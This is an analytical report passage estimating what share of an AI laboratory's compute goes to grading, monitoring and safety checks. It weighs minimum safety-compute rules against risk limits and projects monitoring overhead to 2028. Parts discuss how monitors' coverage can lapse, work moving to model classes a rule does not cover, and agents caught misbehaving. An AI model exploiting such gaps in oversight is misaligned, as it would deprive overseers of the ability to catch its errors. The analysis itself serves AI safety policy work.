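Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest robust definition of capabilities work would include everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt narrow kinds of safety and product work, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. Dropping them would make evasion harder but do considerable harm to evaluation. Under a cap on capabilities compute, every chip-hour used for monitoring would leave one less for training, which would give companies a new reason to monitor less.

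### Rewarding compute or results

The main objection to a minimum share is that it rewards companies for using compute, even if the compute achieves nothing. A company that had to use a fixed amount of compute for safety would gain much less from making its safety checks more efficient, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers, because it couldn't use the saved compute for research or for serving customers.

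Under a fixed minimum, a company could use the compute it saves through better monitoring for other safety work. Suppose it must use 25 units of compute for safety, and a better design reduces its monitoring from 5 units to 0.25. The other 4.75 could go to a stronger reviewer, more tests or alignment research. The minimum causes waste only if the company has nothing useful to do with the compute, or chooses work that is easy to report. Waste is more likely with a minimum of 25% than 5%, because the company would have to expand its safety work quickly and would need enough researchers to direct it.

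The usual reply is that auditors can count chip-hours but can't measure safety. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation* makes a similar case for disclosing spending, acknowledging that companies would try to disguise it but arguing that this is much easier to detect than "hidden risks in inscrutable matrices" (a model's parameters). That is probably true of a company's total compute, but it is much less true of the share for safety, because the auditor has to judge what each job was for.

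Auditors can also measure some results by staging incidents and counting how many a monitor catches, or by paying testers to look for ways around a filter, as Anthropic does. Such tests cover only the failures that someone thought of, but they would show whether a monitor uses a lot of compute and catches little.

Other proposals limit capabilities directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A laboratory would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so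 a model could become much more capable without its loss changing.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government act only when a particular kind of automated AI research passes a risk threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety or to wider use of existing models. This avoids choosing a percentage in advance, but somebody would have to set the thresholds, and IFP considers the risks hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

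The AI Futures Project does not think constant shares are the best rule. Most of the extra time they provide comes while models are relatively weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. Constant shares also give a company no particular reason to withdraw a model that it has caught misbehaving. The group would prefer independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and the government to set a limit on it, for example an average of 1% a month. It thinks this system would take longer to prepare and be easier for companies to pressure or governments to abuse, so it suggests starting with simpler rules. Under a risk limit, a company could gain permission to move faster by using a monitor that caught more incidents with less compute, which it could never do under a minimum share.

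## An estimate for a whole laboratory, and where the share is heading

No laboratory has published how much compute it already uses for checking, so none of these proposals starts from such a figure. The cases covered so far allow a rough estimate. The table lists them with their denominators. "Modelled" means someone calculated the figure from model sizes, list prices or assumed values.

| Date | What the checks covered | Figure | Percentage of | Basis |
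|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT's rollouts | 0.7% | arithmetic in reinforcement learning | Modelled |
| 2025 | Rollouts of a 14B model | 5–13% | training time | Measured |
| 2026 | Medical answers, graded against rubrics | 37% | chip-hours of the run | Measured |
| 2025 | DeepSeek's proofs in its longest searches | 86–98% | compute for the search | Modelled |
| November 2026 | The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, compiled and checked once | 2% | minimum cost of writing it | Modelled |
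| 2026 | A large code change, with one thorough review | 34% | price of writing it | Modelled |
| 2025 | Maths solutions, with a small scoring model | 2% | compute for generating them | Measured |
| 2025 | Maths solutions, with a verifier as large as the solver | 155% | compute for generating them | Measured |
| Early 2025 | Claude conversations, for weapons misuse | 23.7% | compute for the conversations | Modelled |
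| January 2026 | The same | about 1% | compute for the conversations | Measured, method unpublished |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's safety work, only partly checking | 6% | research compute | Measured |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's own agents and rollouts | roughly 20% | inference under monitoring | Measured, early estimate |
| 2026 | One model, on a full capability index | 0.01% | a $100 million training run | Modelled |
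| July 2023 | OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence | 20% | compute secured by that date | Promised |
| 2023 | Safety and ethical use (Bengio and colleagues) | at least 33% | research budgets | Proposed |
| August 2026 | Safety research (AI Futures Project) | 5%, later 25% | all of a company's compute | Proposed |
| 2026 | Safety (ptd) | 25% | all of a company's compute | Proposed |

A simple average of this column would be meaningless because the figures apply to different amounts of compute. Combining the measured figures means weighting each one by the compute it applies to, which requires knowing how a laboratory divides its compute.

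### How laboratories divide their compute

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took total spending on research compute from the accounts that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of training each released model from the number of operations it took. For example, 3 × 10^24 operations take 3.4 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second but run at 25% of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $6.7 million.

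Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch AI earlier estimated OpenAI's 2024 share at 9.6%, about $500 million of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax's figure is the least certain, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without the company's video models, the figure falls to 12.2%.

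These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably take a larger share of operations than of spending.

| Company and period | Research | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | more than in 2025 | less than in 2025 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | — |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | — |
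| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | under a third | — |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

OpenAI's split comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The final-run percentages for the Chinese companies cover slightly different periods from the other columns.

The newest figures come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The research share appears to have risen since 2025, but the 2025 split may not be comparable. Epoch AI estimated that split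 from press reports, treating the whole cost of sales as inference compute, and calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

### Low, central and high estimates

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute, including all its checking. Based on Anthropic's filing, 30 units serve customers and 70 go to research. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figure, a tenth of the research compute, or 7 units, goes to final runs.

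The remaining 63 units cover very different kinds of work, and no laboratory has published a breakdown. The estimate assumes that a third of them, 21 units, go to reinforcement learning experiments, and that final runs divide equally between pre-training, which needs no grader, and reinforcement learning.

Agents that help with research get their own line in the estimate because OpenAI's monitoring applies to some of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If usage is lognormal, as is common when a few people use far more than the rest, the average is about $3,800. For an assumed 1,500 researchers, that comes to $5.7 million a day. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so researchers'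 agents would account for about 4%. The true cost is below list price, but other employees use agents too. The estimate therefore gives agents 4 units, which leaves 38 for other research.

The next table multiplies each stage's compute by the share that goes to evaluation. The shares are fractions of a total that includes evaluation, so an overhead of 20% appears as 16.7% (20/120).

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis for the units | Basis for the shares |
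|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs, pre-training | 3.5 × 0% = 0 | 3.5 × 0% = 0 | 3.5 × 0% = 0 | Final runs estimated by Epoch AI, half assumed | No grader |
| Final runs, reinforcement learning | 3.5 × 1% = 0.04 | 3.5 × 16% = 0.56 | 3.5 × 42% = 1.47 | As above | Measured on small models, plus OpenAI's 20% |
| Reinforcement learning experiments | 21 × 1% = 0.21 | 21 × 16% = 3.36 | 21 × 42% = 8.82 | Assumed | As above |
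| Research agents | 4 × 1% = 0.04 | 4 × 33% = 1.32 | 4 × 50% = 2.00 | Usage measured, headcount assumed | Monitoring measured, code review assumed |
| Other research | 38 × 1% = 0.38 | 38 × 3% = 1.14 | 38 × 10% = 3.80 | Remainder | Assumed |
| Serving customers | 30 × 1% = 0.30 | 30 × 4.8% = 1.44 | 30 × 17% = 5.10 | Reported by Anthropic, rounded | Low measured, others assumed |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **7.8** | **21.2** | | |

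For reinforcement learning, the low case assumes that programs grade nearly everything and that there are no monitors. The central case starts with 100 chip-hours, with 70 for generation, 10 for grading and 20 for updates, much like the measured runs with 14-billion-parameter models. If half the generation uses tools and monitoring adds 20% to the compute for that half, monitors take another 7 chip-hours. Evaluation then takes 17 of 107 chip-hours, or 16%. The high case also starts with 100 chip-hours, but 37 go to grading, the same share as in the medical rubric run. It assumes 40 chip-hours of generation, and monitoring all of it at the same 20% rate adds 8. Evaluation then takes 45 of 108 chip-hours, or 42%.

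Research agents have an overhead of 1% in the low case, about the same as that of Anthropic's weapons filters. In the central case, monitoring adds 20% and code review adds 30%. In the high case, the two together double the compute. The line for other research covers tests of experimental models and filtering of synthetic data, and its percentages are guesses.

For customers, the low case uses the overhead of the weapons filters alone. The central case allows 5% for filters on more subjects, and the high case uses the 21% implied by Larsen and Dean's illustrative accounts.

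The central estimate is therefore about 8% of all compute. That would be about $700 million on a compute bill the size of Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. The low and high totals would be right only if every input erred in the same direction, so a real laboratory is likely to fall well between them.

Oversight makes up less than half of the central figure. Monitors of rollouts and research agents use 2.1 units and customer filters 1.4, while grading, code review and tests take the rest. OpenAI's 20% comes to about 2% of the whole laboratory's compute, because the monitored work amounts to only about 11 units. The central total is close to the 6% that Anthropic reports for safety, but only by coincidence, since the two figures cover different work.

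### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and monitoring as a share of reinforcement learning | 1–42% | 4.1–14.2% |
| Filters as a share of serving customers | 1–17% | 6.7–11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning as a share of research | 15–60% | 6.0–10.1% |
| Checking as a share of other research | 1–10% | 7.1–10.5% |
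| Checking as a share of research agents' compute | 1–50% | 6.5–8.5% |
| Research as a share of all compute | 50–70% | 7.0–7.8% |
| Final runs as a share of research | 10–23% | 7.8–7.9% |

The estimate depends least on the inputs with the best evidence. Replacing OpenAI's share for final runs with MiniMax's, which is more than twice as high, changes the total by less than a tenth of a point. Varying the compute assumed for grading and monitoring in reinforcement learning changes it by 10 points, and the evidence for that input comes mostly from models far smaller than those at the frontier. If one laboratory published its chip-hours for generation, grading, monitoring and updates, that would narrow the estimate more than any further work on company accounts.

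### What extra checking bought

Whether a share of 8% is too high or too low depends on what another unit of checking would achieve. A rough way to compare the cases is to divide each improvement by the number of times the checking compute doubled. The improvements are in different units, such as incidents caught and questions answered correctly, so where the gains shrink is more informative than how large they are.

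| Change | Increase in compute | Improvement | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, from Luna to Terra | 4 times (assumed) | 43 points more incidents detected | 22 points |
| OpenAI's reviewer, from Terra to Sol | 4 times (assumed) | 16 points | 8 points |
| One judge call to nine, science questions | 9 times | 4.8 points of accuracy | 1.5 points |
| One judge call to nine, maths | 9 times | almost none | about 0 |
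| Checking by Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, beyond the point where it matches voting | 16 times (total compute) | 3.8% | about 1% |
| Testing proofs for specific errors instead of judging them whole | none | 45 points more wrong proofs rejected | — |

Replacing an inadequate checker with a competent one brought large gains, but running the same checker again added little. The formulas for repeated checks predict this pattern when errors overlap. OpenAI's results show diminishing returns even from stronger models.

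The improvements that needed the least compute came from changes in how outputs were checked. A scoring model that added 2% to compute raised accuracy on hard maths by 2.2 points over voting, and Anthropic's weapons filters did no worse in testing after their compute was cut more than twentyfold. In training, one of the rubric graders that used less compute produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader tested. A laboratory that doubled its checking budget without changing its methods would probably gain much less than these results suggest.

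### Coverage, depth and cost since 2022

Three factors determine the overhead of a check:

overhead = coverage × depth × relative cost.

Coverage is the fraction of the work the checker examines. Depth is how much the checker reads and writes for each unit of original work, including repeated readings. Relative compute is the checker's compute per token divided by the generator's. InstructGPT's reward model read everything once and was 3.4% of the generator's size, so its overhead was 1 × 1 × 0.034 = 3.4% of generation. In the earlier example of OpenAI's cascade, a reviewer as large as the agent reads 28% of the activity, including the random sample, at a depth of 0.73, so the overhead is 0.28 × 0.73 × 1, or about 20%.

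| Factor | 2022 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A reward model scored every rollout | Probes read every token of the agent work they cover, and stronger models read a selection | Up for cheap checks, down for some costly ones |
| Depth | One reading and one score | Four readings for a medical rubric, up to 64 analyses of a proof, agents that investigate incidents | Up |
| Relative cost | 3.4% of the generator | Almost nothing for a probe, 100% or more for the strongest reviewers | Down for routine checks, up for difficult ones |

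Coverage grew most in the monitoring of agents, which OpenAI, for example, expanded in August 2026. Checks that use a lot of compute can remain rare even when a lighter check covers everything. About 0.1% to 0.2% of Anthropic's agent activity is flagged for further review, according to IT之家. If a review took five times as much compute as the work itself, these reviews would add at most 1% to the compute used for the work.

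The share of agents' work that people review has probably fallen. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than the people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If a person could review work in a tenth of the time an agent took to do it, reviewing all of it would already fill 31% of each person's working day. With ten times as much agent work, each person would have about three days of review to do every day.

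Coverage can also change when compute moves between classes of model. When OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A monitoring rule that applied to only one class of model could similarly push work into classes the rule doesn't cover.

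Depth has increased because developers now train models on work that a single score can't judge well. The rules that graded DeepSeek-R1-Zero reduced depth, however, and they still work for maths with known answers. A laboratory's average depth therefore depends on its mix of tasks.

AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, but this has little effect on the overhead because it lowers the cost of both generating and checking. The overhead falls only if the computation needed for checking shrinks faster than the computation needed for generating, as it did when Anthropic's filters began to reuse computation that Claude had already done.

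A chart of the published percentages would be misleading because most of them aren't comparable. The rise from InstructGPT's 0.7% in 2022 to OpenAI's 20% in 2026 is almost thirtyfold, but the 0.7% is a share of a whole training stage, including its updates, while the 20% covers only inference and is for a different job. Measured against InstructGPT's generation alone, the 2022 figure is already 3.4%. Anthropic's drop from 23.7% to 1% is the only change in the comparison table that tracks one job over time with the same kind of denominator, and even those two figures may refer to Claude models with different prices.

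### Three projections to 2028

The same calculation can be repeated for the end of 2028, using the central estimate as the position at the end of 2026. In every scenario, research agents grow from 4 units to 20, with the extra units taken from other research, which falls from 38 to 22. Monitoring covers all reinforcement learning rollouts instead of half.

The growth in agents is an assumption, but it is consistent with OpenAI's plans. The company says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that pace continued, the laboratory would have 16 times as much compute after two years. If the agents' share also rose fivefold over the same period, they would use 80 times as much compute, growing about ninefold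 a year.

With full monitoring, 100 chip-hours of reinforcement learning need 14 more for monitors, which brings evaluation to 24 chip-hours for every 90 of generation and updates. That is an overhead of 26.7%. For research agents the overhead starts at 50%, as before. Each scenario multiplies both overheads by a change in depth and a change in relative cost:

- **Cheaper checks.** Depth stays the same and relative cost falls to a quarter. Anthropic achieved a much larger cut with its filters, but for an easier job.
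- **Deeper checks.** Relative cost falls to a quarter, and the laboratory uses the savings to make each check four times as deep.
- **Harder work to judge.** Each check has to be four times as deep to catch the same share of problems, and relative cost doesn't fall, because cheap checkers no longer cope.

Checking for customers and checking for other research stay at their central percentages and together add 1.44 + 0.66 = 2.1 units in each case. Rounding may make totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.

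| Scenario | Reinforcement learning | Research agents | Total share | Evaluation compute, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checks | 24.5 × 6.3% = 1.5 | 20 × 11.1% = 2.2 | 5.9% | 12 times |
| Deeper checks | 24.5 × 21.1% = 5.2 | 20 × 33.3% = 6.7 | 13.9% | 29 times |
| Harder work to judge | 24.5 × 51.6% = 12.6 | 20 × 66.7% = 13.3 | 28.1% | 58 times |

Evaluation's share of compute could fall by a quarter or more than triple, depending mainly on whether checking agents' work comes to need less compute relative to doing it. If it does, the share would fall, but the laboratory would still use 12 times as much compute on evaluation as in 2026.

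In the last scenario, the laboratory uses more than a quarter of its compute on checking but catches the same proportion of problems as before. OpenAI warns that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". People also now do a lot of checking that compute figures don't include. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. As agents need less steering, researchers will see less of the agents' work, and automated checks will have to find the mistakes that people used to notice.

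The last scenario may be too pessimistic. It assumes that depth quadruples for every rollout and every agent, but some tasks will still have answers that a program can compare. A cascade could also reserve the deeper checks for a small part of the work if its first stage could still recognise the suspicious cases. Whether it could is uncertain, and a first stage that misses more would have to pass on more work or be supplemented by a larger random sample.

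A laboratory can more easily raise the share of compute it uses for checking while its total compute is growing. In the last scenario, the compute left for everything except checking still grows 12.5-fold in two years, but it would shrink by 22% if the total did not grow. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories could use up most of the world's spare AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry adds capacity. A laboratory that put off deeper checks until then would have to take the compute from work already under way.
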